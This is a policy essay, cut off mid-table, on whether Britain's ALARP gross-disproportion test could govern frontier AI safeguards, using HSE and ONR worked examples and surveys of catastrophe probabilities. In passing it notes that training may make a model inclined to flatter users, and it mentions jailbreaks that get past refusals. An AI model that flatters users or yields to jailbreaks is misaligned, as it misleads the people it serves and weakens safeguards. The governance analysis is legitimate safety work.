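HSE's draft checklist uses the imaginary example of a chemical plant with a process that could explode, killing 20 people, seriously injuring 40 and slightly injuring 200. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to remove the risk completely.

For each kind of harm, the calculation multiplies together the number of people, the value of preventing one case, the yearly chance of an explosion, and 25 years.

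| Harm | People | Value per case | Benefit over 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

The explosion would do £32.8m worth of harm to people, and there is about a 1 in 4,000 chance that it will happen during the plant's life. Dividing £32.8m by 4,000 gives the same total, £8,200.

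HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000 to prevent the explosion. It would have to justify using a smaller factor. The figure is this low, even though the explosion could kill 20 people, because the analysts think it will almost certainly never happen.

These are 2003 values, and HSE marked them as subject to change before publication. A CBA checklist now appears in HSE's published guidance for its staff, so the draft is more useful for its method than for its prices. With the current value for a fatal injury, the benefit from the deaths alone is:

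20 × £2,264,000 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £11,320

A factor of 10 brings the possible spending to about £113,000. The injuries are harder to update, because HSE now classes them by the time people take off work. If the 40 major injuries are valued at £45,600 each, as absences of a week or more, and the 200 minor ones at £1,300 each, as shorter absences, they add only about £520. That is probably too low, since £45,600 is an average that includes many injuries milder than those from an explosion. Either way, two decades of changes in the values change the result much less than a tenfold error in the probability would.

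HSE also lets a company count only what it needs to spend on the measure itself, so the company cannot price a luxury version and then reject it as too expensive. Which business losses count as costs is a more difficult question. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, because otherwise a struggling firm could expose its workers to more danger than a rich one.

A company subtracts any savings a measure brings from its cost, which can change whether the company has to adopt it. Suppose a measure at the imaginary plant costs £100,000. This is 12.2 times the £8,200 benefit, so with a factor of 10 the company could refuse. If the measure also saves £20,000 in running costs, the net cost is £80,000, or 9.8 times the benefit, and the company has to adopt it.

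### Discounting future costs and benefits

The explosion example treats a pound in the plant's last year as worth the same as a pound today. A fuller analysis would discount later sums, because people generally prefer to receive benefits sooner and pay costs later. HSE's guide uses the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year for costs but an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis*, prepared for proposed changes to the rules on reporting accidents and ill health, uses the same two rates.

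HSE assumes that people will pay more for safety as they become richer, not that they are more patient about safety than about money. The value of preventing a death therefore rises with average income, by about 2% a year when HSE wrote the guide. Discounting that rising value at 3.5% has roughly the same effect as discounting a fixed value at 1.5%. If incomes grew by only 1% a year, the effective rate would be about 2.5%, and future safety would count for less.

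The difference between the rates has a larger effect over longer periods. A £100 cost due in 25 years counts as about £42 today, while a £100 safety benefit in the same year counts as about £69. Discounting at 1.5% reduces the £8,200 benefit in the explosion example to about £6,800, whereas discounting at 3.5% would reduce it to about £5,400.

Discounting can therefore help the case for a safety measure if much of its cost comes late, for example in replacement parts. HSE's draft checklist tells companies to check for this before they reject a measure with large future costs. It also advises caution where a rejection depends on looking more than 50 years ahead. Discounting gives nuclear operators a reason to put off a clean-up, because delay always makes it look cheaper. ONR typically rejects arguments for delaying decommissioning if they rest on discounted costs alone, and expects operators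 to protect future generations as well as the present one.

### Allowing for bad estimates

A company that uses a cost-benefit analysis to reject a measure should also do a sensitivity analysis, varying the uncertain inputs to see whether the answer changes. According to HSE's draft checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. If the cost exceeds the permitted multiple of the benefit by less than that factor, the result is not compelling, unless the company has already used the most cautious value.

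Suppose a measure at the imaginary plant costs £150,000. This is about 18 times the £8,200 benefit, so with a factor of 10 the company seems free to refuse it. But if an explosion is three times as likely as the analysts thought, the benefit is £24,600 and the ratio falls to about 6, so the company should adopt the measure. On these figures, the company could safely reject the measure only if it cost more than £246,000, or more than £820,000 if the probability could be ten times too low.

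In a case like this, the quality of the evidence can matter as much as the disproportion factor. A company with good failure data might be able to stop at £82,000, while a company with poor data might have to consider measures that cost several times as much. This gives companies a reason to find out how dangerous their plants are. It could also lead to a good deal of waste if companies add a margin for every uncertain input and then multiply the result by 10. HSE partly guards against this by asking for "cautious best estimates" of the risk and realistic costs.

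Sometimes the evidence is too poor for any range to be credible. HSE tells its major-hazard inspectors to apply the precautionary principle if there is good reason to think serious harm might occur and the uncertainty is too great for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure with confidence. A plausible causal explanation can be reason enough, even if the harm has never happened. Where the uncertainty is large, HSE expects the company to take measures that appear reasonable, even if data are lacking.

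### What a CBA may not do

HSE and ONR do not let a company use a CBA, however well calculated, to reject good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. Suppose the normal standard for the imaginary plant included a £200,000 pressure-relief system. The company could not use the example's £82,000 figure to avoid installing it, even though the system costs about 24 times the calculated benefit. Without this rule, every operator could challenge any standard with its own estimate of the risk, and the inspector would have to refute each estimate.

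A company also cannot use a cost-benefit analysis (CBA) to justify an unacceptable risk, poor engineering or a breach of some other legal duty. Unacceptable risks need their own rule because a CBA can show that the next safety measure is poor value even when the remaining risk is far greater than anyone should have to bear.

Finally, a CBA alone cannot justify leaving a measure out. ONR wants the case to rest mainly on reasoned arguments about the plant, with the numbers in support. HSE applies the same principle to its own decisions about new rules. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, its governing commission proposed licensing companies that run adventure activities, although the past risk of death was low and licensing is normally used for work like making explosives. The public supported the proposal, and the rules came into force in 1996. HSE attributes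 this to the very high standard of care that society expects from people who take children on such trips. HSE does not ask companies to judge how strongly the public feels about a hazard. They only have to follow the measures that the regulator sets in response.

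## Who proposes the test for frontier AI, and what do they propose?

HSE and ONR tell a chemical or nuclear company which measures to consider, how to value a death and who will check the result. The proposals for frontier AI are much less detailed. Most adopt ALARP or a similar principle and leave the procedure for later. The most direct proposal comes from three researchers at the University of York, who cover gross disproportion in one short paragraph.

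### ALARP in a frontier safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins and colleagues, is mainly a criticism of existing safety cases for AI. In their view, AI researchers have borrowed the name from industries like nuclear power and aviation but left out much of the risk management behind it. A typical frontier safety case is an argument, made around the time of release, that tests have found nothing dangerous. Aerospace engineers also run tests, such as for bird strikes, but they consider an aircraft safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design.

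The York researchers want developers to manage risk from before training until they retire the model, and they include ALARP among the tools for doing so. The duty-holder is the "risk owner", in practice the developer. But the paper's paragraph on ALARP covers only the risk owner's decision to deploy.

A worked example in the paper makes the proposal clearer. A model may be able to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons because its training data included relevant information. The developer cannot remove this risk completely because there is too much data. It therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, so that the model learns to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on ratings may make the model more inclined to flatter its users,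 a side effect the developer may decide to accept.

The example puts the safeguards in a sensible order but gives no costs for them. A British inspector would probably want to know more about the training data. The developer may be unable to remove all the dangerous material, but ONR expects duty-holders to consider partial measures too. The developer would have to explain how much more it could have filtered out, how much risk that would have removed and what it would have cost.

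Feakins and colleagues are also unclear about who judges the result. In one passage, regulators, users and developers decide how much residual risk they will tolerate, but in another, the risk owner decides whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. The paper has no equivalent of the British inspectors and courts, and no disproportion factor or value for the harm prevented. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge part of the gap and call for research on the regulations and standards that could support safety cases for AI.

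### Proportionality across a whole system

Ibrahim Habli, one of the three, had already led a larger York team on a broader scheme, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Its "balanced, integrated and grounded" template starts with an ethical argument about whether anyone should deploy the system at all. The arguments below it cover the safety of the wider system, such as a vehicle or a hospital procedure, and of the AI models inside it.

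The BIG argument relies on "risk proportionality", a looser idea than gross disproportion. The argument's main ethical claim is that the benefits, remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected, and in particular that no group bears risks without benefits. ALARP does not require this, because a duty-holder could show that the next safeguard costs far more than it is worth even if the people in danger gain nothing from the activity. This matters for frontier AI because an engineered pandemic would kill many people who had never used the model that helped to create it.

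One of the York team's examples is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large changes in the dose of one drug can harm the patient. Across 2,160 cases, the original model recommended such a change 35% of the time, while clinicians treating the same patients had made one 3% of the time. The team changed what the model took into account and penalised sudden dose changes during training, which reduced the model's rate to 8%.

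This is good evidence that safety engineering can improve a model, but it does not show that the remaining risk is ALARP, because the example leaves out what it would take to get from 8% closer to 3%. If it would take only another week of work, the developer would have to do that work.

Habli and colleagues give outsiders a larger role than the later York paper does. They expect the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to understand and accept the trade-offs. They suggest some form of risk-benefit analysis but no formula, and they admit few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into specific requirements.

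### Earlier and neighbouring proposals

ALARP had already appeared in the discussion of frontier safety cases in 2024, when Buhl and colleagues considered what "safe enough" could mean. They described the three risk regions that other industries use, with ALARP in the middle. They explained ALARP as a duty to implement "all reasonable mitigations", without mentioning gross disproportion. It was one of several options. A developer could also compare its system with an alternative, as makers of driverless cars do when they aim to be at least as safe as a human driver.

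In their proposal, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and senior managers or a regulator make the decision. They thought the cost of compliance would be bearable because frontier AI has only a handful of developers, most of them well funded. That supports imposing the system on these companies, but it does not help decide whether a particular safeguard is reasonably practicable, because HSE disregards what a company can afford.

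Carnegie UK's *Response to House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry* (2023) drew directly on the 1974 Act. The charity argued that the Act's focus on outcomes would suit large language models, and that both developers and the businesses using their models should be responsible for their choices. Existing regulators would supervise them and could charge AI suppliers for the work. Carnegie UK's earlier proposal for a duty of care on social media companies, which also drew on health and safety law, influenced the Online Safety Bill.

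However, its evidence does not discuss "reasonably practicable", so it leaves open how much a developer would have to spend. It recommends a version of the precautionary principle that lets a possibly harmful activity go ahead under supervision while regulators collect evidence. This approach would work better for harms that build up gradually than for a catastrophe before anyone has collected much evidence.

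*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) provides a method for measuring risk but has a narrower subject, complex models (including neural networks) that engineers might introduce into safety-critical work. The duty-holder estimates the average harm from wrong or misused outputs, takes account of the benefits, and compares the model with the alternatives. The paper defines ALARP as reducing risk until further reduction becomes "disproportionate", again without "grossly". The method is promising where engineers can check a model's predictions against measurements, but it would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that millions of people use for purposes its developer never considered.

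Other recent British proposals concentrate on who should regulate developers. In August 2026, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by the AI policy writer oliritchie, called for a regulator to enforce the commitments that most frontier companies made voluntarily at Seoul, including testing before deployment. To make models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around their safeguards), for example, the government could ask a few developers to do the work once, or ask thousands of intermediaries who lack the expertise. This is a strong argument for making the developer a duty-holder, but the article does not propose a test for how much the developer must do.

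The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of defined acceptable risks, safety evidence before release and a power to stop a developer. Filling these gaps would provide much of what the York proposals lack. But Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government had still not agreed how far its rules should go.

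| Source | Who must act | What they decide | Who judges | How they measure cost and risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feakins and colleagues | The "risk owner", in practice the developer | Whether to deploy | Mainly the risk owner | Left open |
| Habli and colleagues | Developers and operators | Whether a whole AI system is acceptable | People affected, or regulators for them | Risk-benefit analysis, with no formula |
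| Buhl and colleagues | The developer | Mainly whether to deploy | A reviewer, then managers or a regulator | Risk thresholds or substitutes for them; no method for cost |
| Carnegie UK | Developers and deployers | How to develop and use models | Existing regulators | Left open |
| *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* | The engineering duty-holder | Whether to use a complex model | The duty-holder | Average harm, taking account of benefits |

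### What developers use now

Frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and tests whether the model is close to having it. If it is, the developer must add certain protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found such thresholds in every policy it covered. The usual protections were stronger security against theft of the model and safeguards against misuse after deployment.

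California's frontier AI statute (text from Counsel Stack) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds and mitigations, but developers still choose them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the federal government to set minimum standards for these frameworks. ARI also complains that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

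Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list ALARP among the established ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They find that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who might want to misuse the model. This is the main weakness of such thresholds, because they measure what a model can do, which is only part of the risk. It also makes a particular safeguard harder to justify, because the developer has not connected the safeguard to a specific way people could get hurt.

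Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies apply their thresholds differently. In its 2025 framework, Meta treated them more like tripwires, and crossing one could lead the company to withhold a model or stop developing it. Anthropic and OpenAI used theirs to trigger successive levels of protection. Many developers leave no safety margin, so a model that tests just below a threshold might cross it when somebody gives the model better tools.

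Some developers refer to proportion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Microsoft's framework promises "proportional mitigations" that keep risks at "an appropriate level", but found no proof that the company's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Anthropic's policy calls for safeguards that scale with potential risks, which Habli and colleagues regard as consistent with their own approach. None of this commits a company to keep adding safeguards until the next one would be grossly disproportionate. In their discussion of acceptance criteria, Ziosi and colleagues do not name any developer that uses ALARP.

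Capability thresholds have practical advantages. An outsider can check a test result more easily than a judgement about disproportion, and a developer knows in advance what will trigger extra protections. Thresholds are most useful while models remain below them, because the developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues expected that developers would eventually be unable to make that argument as models improved.

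An AI model may already be clearly capable of serious harm in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos model, as oliritchie notes, found thousands of previously unknown security vulnerabilities. Once a model is that capable, the harder question is how many safeguards are enough, which is the kind of question ALARP is meant to answer. A threshold could identify the models that need close attention, and ALARP could then be used to decide how much their developers must do.

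### The case for the test

The best argument for ALARP is that it makes the developer justify not adding more safeguards, and that the standard rises as safeguards get cheaper. Suppose a system for monitoring misuse would cost £60m a year and prevent an average of £5m of harm a year. The cost is 12 times the benefit, so the developer could refuse to install it if the disproportion factor were 10. If the cost falls to £40m the next year, the ratio is 8 and the developer must install it, although neither the model nor the law has changed. A capability threshold would not become stricter in this way unless somebody rewrote the protections attached to it.

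Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers update their safety cases at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak. A developer under an ALARP duty would also need to watch for better or cheaper safeguards, including those invented by rivals, and reopen its case when one became available.

Putting the burden of proof on developers is valuable because they know far more about their models than anyone else does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes a duty of care for frontier developers, supported by thorough documentation. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person generally has to prove that the developer was careless, which would be very difficult without such records. The *Edwards* rule would put that burden on the developer instead.

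A burden of proof has little effect unless the developer has to satisfy somebody else. If the risk owner decides for itself that the next safeguard is grossly disproportionate, as in the York paper, the British test loses most of its main advantage. The United States had almost the opposite problem in 2026. ARI reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria, so developers had to satisfy the government but had no published test to meet.

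### The first objection

The obvious objection is that a developer could satisfy the test and still release a very dangerous model. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the only remaining safeguards are extremely expensive or barely work. A developer that has adopted every other safeguard could argue that the risk is ALARP, but many people would still find it unacceptable. Oliritchie argues that even a 1% chance of AI going "really, really badly" would be unconscionably high, and cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who puts the chance at 25%. These figures are for AI in general, not any single model, but they explain why a promise to do everything reasonable might not reassure anyone.

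Feakins and colleagues answer that some residual risk is unavoidable. A nuclear plant, for example, always has some chance of a radioactive spill. A developer that documents each risk, what it did about it and why it did no more at least gives other people something to challenge. This argument is a reasonable defence of accepting small risks, but it does not justify accepting a large risk merely because nobody knows how to reduce it.

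A better reply is that British regulators do not use ALARP alone. In the three-region scheme that Buhl and colleagues describe, a developer could not use ALARP to justify a risk in the unacceptable region. The York paper lists setting an acceptable level of risk as a usual step in risk management, but it does not give one for frontier AI. The objection therefore applies mainly to ALARP without an upper limit, although somebody would still have to choose the limit and show that a model's risk was below it.

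Supporters could also point out that delaying or withholding a model is a precaution. A developer that had run out of other safeguards would then have to prove that the cost of waiting was grossly disproportionate to the risk. How hard this would be to prove depends heavily on whether the model's benefits count as part of the cost.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes strict liability for the remaining risk. Its model bill treats frontier AI like other abnormally dangerous activities, partly because reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger. A developer would have to pay for the harm its model caused even if the developer had followed industry practice and done nothing wrong. This would give it a financial reason to keep reducing risk after ALARP allowed it to stop. But a large enough catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns, and compensation would come too late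 for anyone killed. Strict liability could therefore supplement a duty to reduce risk before release, but it would be a poor substitute for one.

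## What could count as good practice for a frontier model?

The proposals for frontier AI leave out the comparison with good practice, which settles most British cases. Frontier developers now share a fair number of safety practices, and twelve had published them by December 2025. No British regulator has judged whether these practices are good enough.

### How HSE recognises good practice

A standard counts as good practice only if HSE judges that it satisfies the law, so an industry cannot simply declare its own habits good practice. HSE discusses possible standards with employers, trade associations, trade unions, suppliers, safety professionals and other government departments, and looks for a consensus on what is ALARP. Once HSE has accepted a standard, an inspector and a firm mostly argue about whether it fits the firm's circumstances and whether the firm has applied it properly.

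Frontier AI has no equivalent process. The AI Security Institute knows a lot about the models but has no power to make the final judgement. It is also unclear who would take the unions' place. Unions represent the workers whom a machine or chemical might injure, but most of the people a misused model could kill have no connection to the developer. Without someone to represent them, the consensus would be mainly among AI companies.

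ONR counts equipment, training, decision-making procedures, methods of risk analysis and safety policies as "practice", so both a testing routine and a filter that blocks dangerous requests could qualify. The practice must also be relevant to the case. For example, many developers guard their model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, but this protection is irrelevant to a model whose weights the developer has already given away.

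Under HSE's procedure for new technology, a frontier developer could begin with ordinary information security, such as limiting which staff can copy the weights and logging who does. It would then have to argue from first principles on matters specific to AI, such as how well the model's refusals stand up to a determined user. ONR adds that where the risk is high or the circumstances are novel, good practice is usually only a starting point for a more detailed argument. So if a model might help to cause a catastrophe, its developer would need to make that further argument even with a full set of recognised controls in place.

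Developers might prefer to argue that a new model's safeguards are adequate because they match the last model's. The nuclear industry can make a similar argument. DESNZ's *Ways of Working* (2025), which the energy department drew up with the industry and its regulators, lets a company rely on a practice accepted elsewhere, such as by copying an existing plant, without a new study from first principles. But the practice has to be "genuinely relevant". A second reactor of the same design is about as dangerous as the first, whereas a new AI model usually differs from its predecessor in how dangerous it is. OpenAI found that its o1-preview model could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. It later judged that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were close to giving novices meaningful help with such threats, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety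 Policies* records. Safeguards that were adequate for o1-preview may therefore not have been adequate for deep research.

### What developers already promise

The best evidence of common practice is the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By then, twenty companies had promised to publish a safety policy, and twelve had done so.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) | Missing from |
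| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| When or how often to test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

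All twelve also provide for updating the policy. Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI include every element. None of the twelve companies is Chinese. The first edition, in August 2024, found capability thresholds in every policy it studied, so agreement on them has weakened as more companies have published policies. These counts cover only what companies have written down, and an inspector would want to know what they do in practice.

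Public bodies have endorsed most of these elements, but only weakly. California requires a framework that covers thresholds, mitigations, outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights, but the developer decides how much to do about each. The EU's Code of Practice calls for risk tiers based on what a model can do.

**Safeguards against misuse** have the widest support, since every policy includes them, but companies differ on when stronger safeguards become necessary. In the versions compared, Anthropic's first threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerned significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. G42 was concerned about someone with only introductory biology. OpenAI compared the help a novice would get from a model with the help available from 2021 tools, and Microsoft gave its lowest rating to a model that offered only information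 that was already public. An inspector could not enforce a requirement to "have safeguards" as readily as one that sets the height of a guard rail. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

**Protection of weights** is probably the candidate most ready to be recognised as good practice. Eleven of the twelve policies include it, much of the work is ordinary security, and an inspector can check who has access to a server. The remaining question is how strong an attacker the developer should prepare for, and the policies typically call for defence against more sophisticated attackers as a model becomes more dangerous.

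**Evaluation before release** has more explicit public backing. Companies promised it at the AI summit in Seoul, and the AI Security Institute runs its own tests. Nine policies commit the company to a timetable for testing, but only seven commit it to drawing out everything the model can do. The second commitment matters at least as much as the first, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. If a regulator recognised testing before release as good practice without requiring the second commitment, a developer could comply with poor tests.

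**Outside assessment** is a weaker candidate for good practice than its score of twelve implies. The "accountability" element covers both internal and external oversight, and some early policies stated only an intention to explore external oversight. The British government has declined to make independent tests compulsory.

Published standards would normally carry a good deal of weight, but Ziosi and colleagues find that the main international ones for AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, largely predate general-purpose models. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, covers anything uncertain that might affect an organisation's objectives, including opportunities, so a developer could follow it conscientiously and mainly protect its own business. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is about harm to people. The comparison of safety policies does not count how many developers follow either. NIST, the American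 standards agency, asks organisations, in its framework, to specify what a system is for, which is hard to do for a model that people use for almost everything.

The AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offer more specific guidance. In ONR's ranking, guidance from either would come below a regulator's own.

### One careful developer

In its guide for staff, HSE lists as a fallacy the idea that a high standard must be ALARP if a few employers have adopted it. A firm may do more than the law requires because it wants to be the best, or because it has made a deal with its workforce.

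One unusually careful AI developer therefore does not bind its rivals. HSE does not say how many companies beyond "a few" must follow a practice before it counts as good practice. Seven of the twelve companies promise thorough testing, but that majority alone would not create a duty for the other five. Nor would agreement among all twelve prove that a practice was good enough.

The rule gives rivals only limited protection, however. Where no recognised practice exists, each developer still has to ask what more it could do and why it has not done it. A safeguard that already works at another company is an obvious candidate, and it is hard to argue that adopting it is impossible. If the safeguard costs £4m a year and would prevent an average of £1m of harm a year at a second developer, the ratio is 4. With a disproportion factor of 10, that developer must adopt it, even if only one other company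 has done so. A third developer, with a much less capable model, may refuse because the same £4m would prevent only £200,000 of harm, a ratio of 20. The first company's example gives a regulator useful evidence about feasibility and cost, even though it does not set a standard.

### Going back on a promise

HSE also lets a firm replace a standard it set for itself with a lower one that HSE accepts as ALARP, such as an Approved Code of Practice. This is sensible, because firms would be reluctant to try expensive voluntary improvements if they could never reverse them. California's approach has some of this drawback, because a statute that holds a developer to its own policy gives it a reason to promise less.

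OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a test case. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. Version 2, published in April 2025, dropped the category, and OpenAI decided to handle persuasion through other policies. The change brought OpenAI closer to the rest of the industry. Of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list persuasion or manipulation as a threat.

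OpenAI moved towards what its competitors do, but that would not be enough under HSE's rule, because no regulator has accepted their practices as ALARP. OpenAI could instead show that its other policies control the risk at least as well, or produce sound evidence that persuasion by AI is much less dangerous than people thought in 2023. HSE accepts weaker controls when a hazard turns out to be smaller, provided that the remaining risk is still ALARP. Until somebody recognises a standard for frontier AI, developers have no accepted level of control to fall back on and must justify each weakening of their controls on its merits.

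### A bar that is too low, or one that keeps rising

There is an argument for leaving things this way for now. HSE assumes that the people who set a standard weighed cost against risk correctly. That assumption is hard to extend to policies that competing companies wrote for themselves and that no regulator could reject. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging practice in frontier AI may undermine established risk management. If a regulator recognised the common elements of these policies as good practice too early, a developer that met a weak standard could cite it in its defence, and an inspector who wanted more would have to argue against the regulator's own guidance.

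People in the nuclear industry worry about the opposite error. Fingleton found that companies rarely challenge regulators, so that "ever-higher standards become entrenched" whatever they cost. The same thing could easily happen with AI. If the developer of the most capable model has a second model check every answer for dangerous biology, inspectors might see that it works and begin to expect it everywhere, including at a company whose model is too weak at biology to help anyone do harm. Costs would rise across the industry, but risk would fall only at companies whose models were dangerous without the check.

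HSE says duty-holders should review new controls from time to time, but the best control available is not necessarily reasonably practicable. It accepts that some old plant will never meet modern standards, though the owner should still consider a partial upgrade or some alternative.

This relief would need adjusting for AI. ONR may accept that an ageing plant is not worth improving if its closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years, and the time left is short compared with its design life. Almost every AI model will be obsolete within ten years, so a developer could use the ten-year figure to avoid ever improving a model after release. Comparing the time left with the model's expected life makes more sense. A developer has a reasonable excuse for not rebuilding a model's safeguards a month before withdrawing it, but not a month after releasing it. If the weights are public,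 the developer cannot fix a closing date.

ONR tried to avoid both errors in 2026. In February it announced a new policy team to correct misunderstandings about good practice, partly through workshops for inspectors and industry. ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) described good practice as whatever the industry widely accepts as effective. On its own, that description would work poorly for AI, because it would let developers set the standard. HSE's definition is safer because it also requires the regulator's judgement.

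ONR's policy, published on 30 September, partly addresses this concern. According to the summary in Wangmo's article, inspectors may draw on international sources and sectors other than nuclear power, as well as the usual codes and guidance, to inform an independent judgement. An AI regulator with the same freedom could compare a developer's security with that of a bank or a weapons laboratory rather than accept the AI industry's own average. Companies also remain free to meet their duty in other ways, which should slow the upward drift that Fingleton described, but only if they are willing to argue with their regulator. ONR maintains that the policy does not lower the required standard.

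Borrowing from other sectors would help much more with some candidate practices than with others. Banks and laboratories have long experience of keeping thieves out, but very little that would help anyone judge whether a model has revealed all its abilities in a test, or whether its refusals will withstand the next jailbreak. On those questions a developer would soon find no established practice to follow and would have to compare the risk with the sacrifice directly.

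## Can costs be compared with a catastrophe whose probability is unknown?

Comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm from a catastrophe requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Engineers usually start from past accidents, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophic one. The comparison is still useful, because a developer often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below a certain level. It has much more serious problems when the possible loss is human extinction.

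### A safeguard that costs £100m a year

In this invented example, there is some yearly chance, p, that a person will use a developer's model to cause an event that kills 100,000 people. A monitoring system would halve that chance and cost £100m a year. Each death counts as £2.5m, close to the values that HSE and pipeline operators use.

The event would do 100,000 × £2.5m = £250bn of harm. The yearly benefit of halving its chance is therefore:

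½ × p × £250bn = p × £125bn

Dividing the cost by the benefit gives:

£100m ÷ (p × £125bn) = 1 ÷ (1,250 × p)

| Yearly chance of the event | Yearly benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Result with a disproportion factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £125,000 | 800 | Developer may refuse |
| 1 in 100,000 | £1.25m | 80 | Developer may refuse |
| 1 in 12,500 | £10m | 10 | Turning point |
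| 1 in 1,250 | £100m | 1 | Developer must adopt |
| 1 in 1,000 | £125m | 0.8 | Developer must adopt |

If the chance is 1 in a million, the cost is 800 times the benefit, far beyond any disproportion factor that British regulators have suggested. If it is 1 in 1,000, the benefit exceeds the cost, so even an ordinary cost-benefit rule would require the system. A disproportion factor of 10 would require it at any chance above 1 in 12,500, where the ratio of cost to benefit, 1 ÷ (1,250 × p), equals 10.

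That figure is a break-even probability, so the developer only has to say whether the event is less likely than 1 in 12,500 a year, not exactly how likely it is. Under the British burden of proof, a developer that wants to refuse the system has to show that the event is less likely than that, so poor evidence counts against the developer.

The general formula is:

break-even probability = C ÷ (k × r × L)

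Here C is the yearly cost, k is the disproportion factor, r is the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and L is the loss if the event happens. The effectiveness of the safeguard matters as much as the size of the loss. If the monitoring system removed 5% of the risk instead of 50%, the break-even probability would rise tenfold, to 1 in 1,250. A developer that wanted to avoid the expense could argue that the system hardly works. That argument would be harder to defend if the developer had relied on the same system to justify releasing its last model.

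### How far apart the estimates are

Some analysts break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for one scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs: how many people have various levels of scientific training, what share of them could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

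Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack now, and that almost none of them would want to. The number would rise to 981,000 if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make influenza in a laboratory and also helped with planning the attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, if no safeguards were added. The 90% interval around the 1.0% runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) reviewed the model and gave their own figures, which had a median of 0.6%.

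Another approach is to ask experts for the final probability directly. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about the chance of any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, the same scale as the invented event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Righetti worked on both studies, so their similar results are not independent confirmation.

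The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and a 1% chance if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

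The highest figures come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if nobody added further safeguards.

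| Source | Event | Estimate | Rough yearly chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker, if AI gives substantial help | 1.0% a year | 1 in 100 |
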